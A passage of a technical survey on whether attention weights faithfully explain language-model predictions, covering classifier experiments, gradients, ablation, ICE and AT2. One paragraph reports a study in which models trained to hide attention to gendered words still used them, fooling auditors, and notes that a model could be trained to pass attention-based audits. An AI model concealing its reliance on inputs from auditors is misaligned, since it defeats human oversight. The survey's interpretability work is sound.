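Here a_f is the strength of feature f at the position that reads, b_g is the strength of feature g at the position it reads from, and d_f and d_g are the features' directions. W combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of concepts raised or lowered the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between two features. This calculation uses the value vectors and output projection as well as the attention weight.

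In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seemed to combine a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only when calculating attention scores for selected heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The researchers also asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found "concordance" heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance" heads, which attend to it when the two don't match. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the heads' queries shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An attention map averaged over heads could show strong attention to "banana" in both cases, even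 though the heads responsible supported opposite answers.

These interventions are good evidence that the features affected where the heads attended, but they cover only a handful of prompts. The method requires a sparse autoencoder for every layer and a lot of manual inspection. It explains individual scores, but a token's weight also depends on other tokens' scores, and the researchers can't yet find the important competing effects automatically. Some information also ends up in the error terms. In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but the team couldn't fully trace how the model had computed that feature because of the error terms.

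The "Aunt Sally" test also required changes to roughly 3–10% of heads. The researchers suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so. When they froze attention in the heads they weren't editing, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) addresses the same question by looking for low-dimensional features that a model writes into some tokens and reads from others. But a head may have other roles in other prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect their labels to hold across all texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining attention heads, modelled on tools that show how a feature or neuron behaves across a model's full range of data.

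## Tests that change the attention weights of text classifiers

The best-known dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions dates from 2019 and concerned models far simpler than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers directly changed the attention weights of small text classifiers and checked whether the predictions changed. These classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the arguments apply to any model with attention.

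Most of the classifiers were recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a running vector as it goes. These networks read in both directions, which gave each token t a hidden state hₜ, a vector that could contain information from the whole text. The attention layer gave each hidden state a weight αₜ, and the model made its prediction from the weighted sum:

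ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is the learned output layer, and σ turns its score into a probability. In the simplest version, each text had one set of weights, which were easy to draw as a heatmap over the words. However, a recurrent network, unlike a transformer, mixes the words together before it computes any attention weights.

### Comparing attention with gradients and word removal

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights have two properties they would expect of a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

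The first test scored each word by its gradient and by leave-one-out, which deletes the word and records how much the prediction changes. The gradients were calculated with the attention weights held fixed, so they measured how much the prediction would change if a word changed slightly but received the same attention. Leave-one-out lets the model recompute the attention weights, and it gave similar results, so fixing the weights probably didn't cause the findings.

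They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. For every pair of words, you check whether both rankings put the same word higher. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means they agree on 55%, slightly more than the roughly 50% expected by chance.

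The researchers also tested a simpler "averaging" model, which replaces the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately. The average correlations with attention were as follows, with a range where the two classes differed:

| Dataset | Recurrent model, gradient | Recurrent model, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
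| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The high figures for the averaging model are expected because, with the attention weights fixed, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its own vector. In the recurrent model, changing one word also changes the hidden states at other words, so it affects the output through many attention weights.

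A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their order in each ranking is mostly noise, which could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but noted that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, that correlation was still more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either measure with attention. They couldn't rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

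### Replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace's second test involved sets of weights that the model could have used but didn't, which they called counterfactual attention distributions. In one example, the recurrent model gave a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap was brightest on "waste".

They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, keeping the hidden states the same. The median change in the prediction was just 0.006. They then searched for weights α̃ that differed as much as possible from the original weights α without changing the prediction by more than a small amount ε:

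maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, it equals the absolute change in either class's probability. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. The team set ε to 0.01 for classification.

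The search found weights for the film review that highlighted "was" and still gave a prediction of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading. For many texts across their datasets, the search found weights almost as far from the originals as possible.

The main exception was the task of identifying patients with diabetes from hospital records. Shuffling the weights changed many of the positive predictions considerably, probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis. When Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the shuffling test, every change to the weights on this dataset reduced the model's F1 score to zero. (F1 combines how many of the positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are right.)

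In Tutek and Šnajder's tests, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by about 4 to 5 points on AG News and SST with the most common type of attention, but by 13 points on IMDB and 14 on 20 Newsgroups. So a small median change for one review doesn't mean the weights were irrelevant to the model's performance.

### Why the prediction often stays the same

The formula for the classifier helps explain these results. Because the output layer is linear, the model's score is the weighted average of the scores that the individual hidden states would get on their own:

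θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ = Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ)

Suppose three words, one of them "was", have scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any set of attention weights then gives a weighted average between −4.7 and −4.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01. Putting all the weight on "was" would give the same verdict, because the hidden state at "was" already contains the information needed to reach it.

Tutek and Šnajder measured how common this is by making predictions from one hidden state at a time. On AG News, the average hidden state gave the predicted class a probability of 0.89. On SST, the average was 0.71, still well above the 0.5 that a neutral word should get.

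In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found that the attention layers in these networks weight hidden states that point in similar directions. On IMDB, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random vectors.

They also found that attention often fell on punctuation, which made up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 29% of the attention. They suggest that the hidden states may summarise the whole text instead of representing individual words. A punctuation mark in these networks can hold information from elsewhere in the text, like the comma after "John hates parties," in Pythia.

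Both teams tried to fix the problem by changing how they trained the models. Tutek and Šnajder penalised each hidden state for moving away from its own word's vector. On SST, shuffling the weights then lowered F1 by 18 points instead of 5, while F1 without shuffling fell by less than 1 point. Mohankumar and colleagues trained the hidden states to differ from one another, after which attention matched gradients more closely. These results support the explanation that mixing between words was a large part of the problem. The training changes don't make the models' heatmaps fully faithful, because a prediction can depend heavily on the weights even if the vectors still contain information from other words. Tutek and Šnajder describe their method as "by no means foolproof".

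### Zeroing weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard for attention by asking only whether the weights rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words the information came from. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the output layer.

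"Is Attention Interpretable?" first tested models whose final attention layer assigns a weight to each sentence's hidden state. It compared removing the hidden state with the highest weight to removing a random one. On one dataset, removing the highest-weighted state changed the decision in 8.7% of texts where removing the random one didn't. The reverse happened in 1.3%, so high weights were somewhat informative. But across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts. One likely reason is that several sentences can contain the same information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in more than one sentence.

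To deal with this, Serrano and Smith removed hidden states one after another, starting at the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A ranking that finds what the decision depends on should need few removals. They compared four:

- attention weight
- the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight
- the product of the weight and the gradient
- a random order

Attention usually did better than the random order but clearly worse than the two rankings that used gradients. In each of the 16 models with an encoder (the part that mixes words before the attention layer), the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals than attention in some texts, and attention did so with fewer in others, but the first group was at least 1.6 times as large. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

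The gradient ranking has an advantage because it reflects the content of each hidden state. In the simple classifier above, the gradient of the score with respect to αₜ is θ · hₜ, which measures how strongly hₜ supports the answer. Attention weight alone can't distinguish a hidden state that supports the decision from one that opposes it, like token C in the first worked example. Removing an opposing hidden state makes the decision more secure.

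Mixing between words mattered here too. Models with a recurrent encoder often kept the same decision until the researchers removed a large share of the words. The decision changed sooner in models that mixed each word only with its near neighbours, and soonest in models with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

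In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing but objected to the substitution experiments. A component trained together with the rest of the model computes the attention weights. Jain and Wallace replaced that component's output with numbers chosen separately for each text. They never showed that any version of the component could produce those numbers, so the alternative heatmaps didn't belong to a real model.

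The search was also loosely constrained, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one probability to match. Wiegreffe and Pinter weren't surprised that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights, and they proposed four tests of their own.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of each classifier that gave every hidden state the same weight. If this version does as well as the original, the task isn't a useful test of attention. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They therefore dropped the two news datasets, including 20 Newsgroups, which had produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations.

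"Attention is not not Explanation" reports training eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights were quite stable on the SST dataset, but on Diabetes they varied a lot between copies for negative cases. Finding very different weights for those cases is therefore weaker evidence that attention misleads.

**A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first while using different attention weights. Its training objective was to minimise

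TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new model, b is the original and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger λ rewards the new model more for attending to different words. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to work with a single set of parameters for all texts.

The trained adversary was more constrained on individual texts than Jain and Wallace's method. For the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", their method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the adversary kept several words above 0.1. The adversary still succeeded overall. On IMDB, one version reached an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model. On Diabetes, a similar change in the weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the adversary's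 overall success supports the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, though they think the original experiments greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

**Frozen weights.** Finally, they trained a simple model that processes each word separately and gave it attention weights from elsewhere. If the recurrent model's weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The F1 scores were:

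| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training produces weights that capture something real about which words matter, and that the adversary's weights aren't an equally good alternative.

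This is good evidence that the original weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the test measures whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, not whether the recurrent model relied on them. The adversary's results on IMDB strengthen the case against heatmaps. Its weights did poorly in the test, with an F1 of only 0.700, yet the adversary itself scored 0.905 with them. It must have gotten much of its information from other words, through the hidden states. A heatmap of this model would show its weights accurately but still mislead an auditor about which words it used.

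Tutek and Šnajder are instead concerned that having to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, may push the trained adversary towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar weights. They also point out that a high JSD doesn't show whether the new weights highlight irrelevant words or a second set of good reasons for the prediction.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

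Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation for a prediction doesn't make an explanation based on attention wrong. Jain and Wallace had already raised the possibility that a prediction could have several plausible explanations, and said they would then want a model to highlight all of them.

Jain answered the reply in a blog post, which Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarised in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* Jain agreed that researchers should study the component that computes the weights rather than a single heatmap, but asked why, in that case, they show heatmaps for a handful of examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

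The disagreement is easier to resolve if you separate two cases that look the same in a substitution test. In the first, a review contains both "waste of time" and "boring", and either phrase is enough for a negative verdict. Moving the weight from one to the other doesn't change the prediction, and both heatmaps highlight a real reason for it. In the second, the network has copied the verdict to every hidden state, so moving the weight to "was" doesn't change the prediction either. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument is a good defence of attention only in the first case. Tutek and Šnajder's predictions from single hidden states suggest that the second case was common, at least on AG News.

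Requiring uniqueness is therefore too strict, but a weaker requirement is reasonable. If an auditor says that a model classified a film review as negative because it attended to "waste", then shifting that attention to irrelevant words should change the classification. If it doesn't, the attention weight doesn't explain the classification. The word "waste" may still have been decisive, since the network could have copied its meaning to the other words' positions. Changing the attention weights can't settle that, but deleting the word from the review and running the model again would test it directly.

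### Does a low correlation with gradients count against attention?

A low correlation shows that two measures disagree, but not which is wrong. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes a 2021 study in which Neely's team compared attention with five other explanation methods. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, and the team concluded that agreement shouldn't be used to test an explanation. Jain and Wallace didn't treat gradients as the truth, and they admitted that there is no objective threshold for a high enough correlation.

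The comparison between their two types of model is more convincing than any single correlation. On SST, τ was about 0.4 for the recurrent model and 0.69 for the averaging model, using the same texts and measure. Noise from irrelevant words should affect both models, so it can't easily explain the gap. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern with a different test. Together, these results suggest that attention indicates the importance of words reasonably well when each vector represents one word, but much less well when the vectors combine information from several words.

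Bibal and colleagues found a wide range of positions in the later literature. Some researchers think that a model with substituted weights is no longer a trained model, which would make the 2019 experiments meaningless. Grimsley's team argues that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, because you can't isolate the attention layer's effect from the rest of the model. Others have tried to make attention explain more by training it to match the words that people highlight. Bibal and colleagues consider this promising, but it mainly makes heatmaps more plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and a model could learn to highlight the right words while using others.

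Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim that attention is always faithful. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they cautioned against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encouraged researchers to test each task and model separately.

### Tasks where the weights matter more

Most of the dispute concerned tasks with a single text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared these with two-text tasks, again using mainly recurrent models. Shuffling the attention weights lowered accuracy on the single-text tasks SST and IMDB by 1.7 and 5.1 points. Accuracy fell by 41 points on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a translation model, shuffling reduced the quality score from 31.3 to 1.6.

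Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention in single-text tasks is just a gate that scales hidden states up or down. They consider attention interpretable in two-text tasks, where the weights also depend on the other text, such as a question.

The design of the models partly explains the size of these drops. In the basic SNLI model, the second sentence could affect the answer only through the attention weights. Setting the weights equal therefore removed that sentence from the calculation, and accuracy fell to 34%, about the same as guessing among three answers. This shows that the weights were essential, but not that the most attended words were the most important. Jain and Wallace's correlations for question answering were, if anything, lower than for film reviews. On CNN articles, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.20.

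### From classifiers to transformers

Transformers have far more attention weights than these classifiers. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 40 heads per layer computes about 160,000 separate sets of weights for a 100-token text. The substituted weights in the classifier experiments affected only a final sum and left the hidden states the same, whereas substituting weights in an early layer of a transformer changes the vectors in later layers, and therefore the later weights too, unless the researcher freezes them.

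Shuffling all of a transformer's attention weights would probably do more harm than shuffling those of the recurrent classifiers. In those classifiers, the recurrent layers had already moved information between words, whereas a transformer moves it only through attention. Shuffling the weights in a single late layer might do less harm, since earlier layers have already mixed information from different words into each vector.

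The problem of mixed vectors does carry over, as Brunner's team showed with gradient measurements on BERT. So does the fact that different weights can produce the same output, which the team proved for individual heads. The view that weights show how information is routed, not whether it is used, is still current. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found almost identical attention patterns whether or not a language model obeyed an instruction to avoid a word, and it describes attention as "not a direct indicator of information use".

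Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Pruthi's team trained several types of model, including BERT, on tasks where gendered words such as pronouns were strong clues to the answer. The team penalized the models for attending to those words. The models still used them, but the words no longer stood out in the attention maps, and people who looked at the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased. A low attention weight on a word therefore doesn't show that a model ignores it, and a developer could train a model to pass an attention-based audit.

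## Attention compared with gradients and ablation in language models

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that most people who use attention as an explanation should instead use a method designed to show which words the model relied on. Papers on the subject often don't say who the explanation is for, but the implied user is typically a developer who wants to know which words mattered most for a prediction. Such a developer needs a faithful explanation and cares less about whether it looks plausible.

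Gradient attribution, relevance propagation and ablation typically cover the whole computation, from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step of it. Attention weights are easy to obtain, but computing gradients takes only one backward pass and one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them as the explanation instead.

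Auditors need faithful explanations as much as developers do, so the argument applies to them too. It doesn't rule out other uses of attention, and Bastings and Filippova consider the role of attention heads a legitimate research topic. But the argument depends on gradients and ablation working reasonably well, and later experiments on language models gave mixed results.

### Attention and gradients in a one-layer model

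Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the mathematical relationship between these methods for a small sentiment classifier with one attention layer and a linear output layer. With a single head, the gradient of the model's score with respect to token t's input vector is

∇ₜ = αₜ [Wᵥᵀθ + (θ · (vₜ − r) / √d) Wₖᵀq]

Here αₜ is the token's attention weight, vₜ is its value vector, r is the head's output, θ is the output layer, q is the query, and Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value vector. The second is the effect of changing its attention weight, and it is large when the token supports the answer much more or much less than the head's output as a whole.

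The attention weight multiplies both terms of the gradient, which explains why attention and gradients partly agree in this model. The first term is the same for every token, so any difference between the attention and gradient rankings comes from the second term.

The team also analysed LIME, a popular ablation method. LIME replaces random sets of words with an "unknown" marker, records the model's score each time and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient is its attribution. For long texts, the coefficient is roughly proportional to

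θ · (αₜvₜ − αₜ′vₜ′)

where αₜ′ and vₜ′ are the weight and value vector of the marker in the same position. If the output layer cancels a token's value vector, the first part is zero however much attention the token gets, as with token A in the first worked example. The second part has nothing to do with the original word. A word with almost no attention could therefore get a sizeable LIME score because the marker that replaced it attracted attention.

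Lopardo and colleagues compare the methods on the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, whether averaged over the heads or taken at its maximum, but LIME and all four gradient methods did not. They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights because they take the output layer into account. However, the paper's formulas cover only one layer, so they leave out the mixing between positions that causes much of the problem with attention weights in language models.

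### What gradients and ablation can miss

Gradients and ablation can both give a score of zero to words that determined the answer. Take the film review that contains both "boring" and "waste of time", either of which is enough for a negative verdict. The model's score for "negative" is

min(1, x₁ + x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the phrases are present and 0 if they aren't. With both phrases present, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Deleting one phrase also leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives both phrases zero too. But deleting both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

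Bastings and Filippova call the gradient version of this problem saturation. Integrated gradients, a method meant to solve it, averages the gradients along a gradual path from a neutral baseline to the real input. If x₁ and x₂ rise together from 0 to 1, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each phrase gets a score of 0.5. With a baseline of 0.5 for both, the output is already at its maximum at the start, and both phrases get zero again. In a language model, the baseline could be a vector of zeros, a padding token or the average token vector. The Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, warns that this choice can change the scores dramatically.

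Ablation can also produce unnatural text, as Sun noted. Because the methods can fail in so many ways, they often disagree. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) extended the earlier comparisons on recurrent classifiers to DistilBERT, a small transformer. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention rollout and five other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across five datasets. But LIME and integrated gradients agreed hardly any better, at 0.11 to 0.29. Agreement was clearly higher only between methods built on the same technique, such as integrated gradients and a variant of it (0.39 to 0.55).

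Neely and colleagues suggested asking people whether explanations match their intuition for a given use, instead of comparing methods with one another, but people's answers would mostly measure plausibility.

### Testing explanations against random words

A more direct test is to keep only the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did this with seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were judging short film reviews (SST-2), judging long ones (IMDB), sorting news by topic (AG News) and deciding how two sentences relate logically (e-SNLI). For each text, the test works as follows:

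1. Rank the tokens by attention, averaged over all heads and layers, or by gradient, and keep the top 20%.
2. Either delete the other tokens or replace them with tokens from other texts, leaving out tokens that hint at an answer. The second option is called infill.
3. Measure how much of the model's original confidence remains.
4. Do the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

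The third step uses the formula

retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its answer. In the paper's example, the model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an empty review gets 0.50. If the explanation keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive" and the score is 0.72, retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. With infill, the same two words score only 0.61, and retention drops to 0.39.

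The random sets matter because, in some texts, almost any fifth of the words may be enough to get the same answer. An explanation that is no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%. Averaged over the seven models, the win rates were:

| Task | Attention, deletion | Attention, infill | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 57% | 53% | 47% |
| Long reviews | 69% | 74% | 65% |
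| Sentence pairs | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| News topics | 56% | 54% | 49% |

With deletion, attention beat gradients on short reviews in every model, but it was only slightly better than random. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On long reviews, attention's win rate with deletion was 95% for Qwen 2.5 and 44% for GPT-2.

Some results depended heavily on whether the other words were deleted or infilled. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, while gradients stayed at about 83% to 84%. An auditor who used deletion would conclude that both methods work well, and one who used infill would conclude that attention is worse than random. In 5 of 28 cases, switching between deletion and infill moved attention's win rate across 55%, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence.

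A smaller test on GPT-2 added a third option, replacing the other words with an "unknown" marker. Attention's win rate fell from 60% with deletion to 13% with the marker, while the gradient's fell from 53% to 22%, reversing their ranking. Basu and Chakraborty consider markers unsuitable for models that generate text, because the output becomes degenerate. They recommend using both deletion and infill and trusting a result more when the two agree. For example, attention scored 77% with both for Qwen 2.5 on sentence pairs.

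With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients often gave the highest scores to words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", and ignored words like "gorgeous". They counted any win rate below 50% as worse than random, but only nine of the 18 were below 45%. Their confidence intervals extend roughly 2 to 6 points either way, so many of the other nine may be no different from chance.

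GPT-2's gradient win rate on sentence pairs also depended on the wording of the prompt: it was 15% with one prompt and 69% with another. However, the model got only about a third of these questions right, as expected from guessing among three answers, so there may have been little reasoning behind its answers for these explanations to capture.

The sentence-pair dataset includes words that people marked as the reasons for the right answer. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations that overlap more with these words have higher win rates, and found correlations between −0.02 and 0.03 in three models. They had enough examples to detect a correlation of about 0.14, so a weaker one is possible. Still, it seems to be little or no evidence of faithfulness when attention highlights the same sentences as human readers, as it did in the theory-of-mind study.

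Gradients can do worse than random words, so they can't serve as ground truth for judging attention. But *ICE* tests only one kind of average attention, and only whether the top-ranked words are sufficient for the answer, so it doesn't prove that attention is generally better.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) found a similar pattern in another task, detecting when a model relies on its memory instead of retrieved documents. The size of the gradient in each layer did no better than chance, scoring 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Average attention to the documents scored 0.85 for Mistral and 0.78 for Llama. Attention weights can therefore help detect this behaviour, whether or not they explain it.

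### Learning which heads to trust

Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead used ablation to learn how much each head's attention weights reveal about influence. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), gives each head a coefficient θₕ. The score for a piece of text s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

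where Aₕ(s) is the total weight that head h gives to the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. The sum covers every head in every layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B means 1,024 coefficients.

Suppose a model has two heads and a document has two sentences. Head 1 gives the first sentence a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.1, while head 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Simple averaging ranks the first sentence higher, by 0.35 to 0.30. If head 1's attention is only weakly related to influence, AT2 might learn coefficients of 0.2 for head 1 and 3 for head 2. The first sentence then scores 0.42 and the second 1.52, which reverses the ranking.

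AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts with the model's responses, and start with equal coefficients for all heads.
2. For each example, make 32 random ablations. Each one hides about half of the tokens by stopping every head in every layer from attending to them.
3. After each ablation, record the probability that the model would still produce its original response, converted to log-odds.
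4. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain visible.
5. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded results.

Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but the coefficients then work for new texts without further ablation. Hiding random halves of a text also reveals some dependencies that leave-one-out misses. In the review with two decisive phrases, the score for "negative" is always 1 when "boring" is visible. When "boring" is hidden, the score is 1 half the time, depending on whether "waste of time" is visible. A linear fit therefore gives each phrase 0.5 instead of the zero it gets from leave-one-out.

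### How well AT2 works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents. They also tested it on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, where AT2 had to score parts of the reasoning trace. They used two measures:

- **Top-5 drop** is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the five highest-scoring pieces of text are removed. A fall of 2.3 means the response has become a tenth as likely.
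- **The linear datamodeling score** is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of text. It tests the scores for the whole text, not just the top few.

AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradient size. It did about as well as a method that fits a separate linear model to each text, which takes dozens or hundreds of new ablations per text. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and those learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

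AT2 is also fast. Even when it has to recalculate the attention weights, it takes less than half as long as one forward pass of the model and an eighth as long as a backward pass. According to the software's PyPI page, the team has published coefficients for a few popular models.

The most useful heads, those with the largest coefficients, were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly across layers in the other two models. An auditor who looks only at the last layer could therefore miss most of them. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces a model's output back to malicious instructions or false information in its context, also found that simply averaging attention weights works less well than using them more selectively.

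AT2 is good evidence for the defenders of attention. It uses only attention weights and coefficients, so the weights must contain a lot of information about which parts of a text a response depends on. But you can't get this information by looking at a heatmap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to run tens of thousands of ablations to find out how informative each head's weights were, and they have to repeat this for each new model. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that researchers should test attention separately for each model and task.

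A single coefficient per head can reduce the influence of a head that writes very little, and it can be negative for a head that suppresses what it reads. But it can't correct for differences between tokens within a head. In the first worked example, token A has 80% of the head's weight and no effect on the answer, yet it would get the largest score from that head whatever the coefficient.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention two other limitations. AT2 adds up separate effects, so it can't represent interactions, such as a phrase that matters only when another is missing. Attention also reflects all the words a model might write next. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both, even though it will write only one.

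The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because AT2 is trained to predict the effects of ablations and both measures are based on ablations. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that these two measures tend to favour methods based on leaving out text. Averaged attention and gradients had no such training, so part of AT2's advantage over them may come from being trained on the kind of task used to evaluate it.

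A separate experiment used AT2 to choose which passages to keep in questions from the HotpotQA dataset, where most passages are distractions. The answers improved more than when averaged attention or 32 new ablations per question were used to choose the passages. This is a more independent check, but it shows only that AT2 finds useful passages, which aren't necessarily the ones the model originally used.

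Even a perfect prediction of these ablations might not identify the right words. When AT2's training hides the comma after "John hates parties", it also hides whatever the model has stored there about John. The comma could then get a high score, even though the information came from "hates". This matters less for sentence-level scores, because the comma and "hates" are in the same sentence.

### How much text the test keeps

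Comparisons between methods can also go wrong if the test keeps more text for one method than for another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two existing measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both treat the score a method gives each word, between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each word with that probability and measures how well the model's output is preserved, while Soft-NC removes each word with that probability and measures how much the output changes. If a method gives every word a high score, Soft-NS therefore keeps more of the text and Soft-NC removes more of it.

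On long film reviews with a Llama model, the averages were:

| Scores from | Words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers came second, ahead of every established method in the comparison, because they kept the most words.

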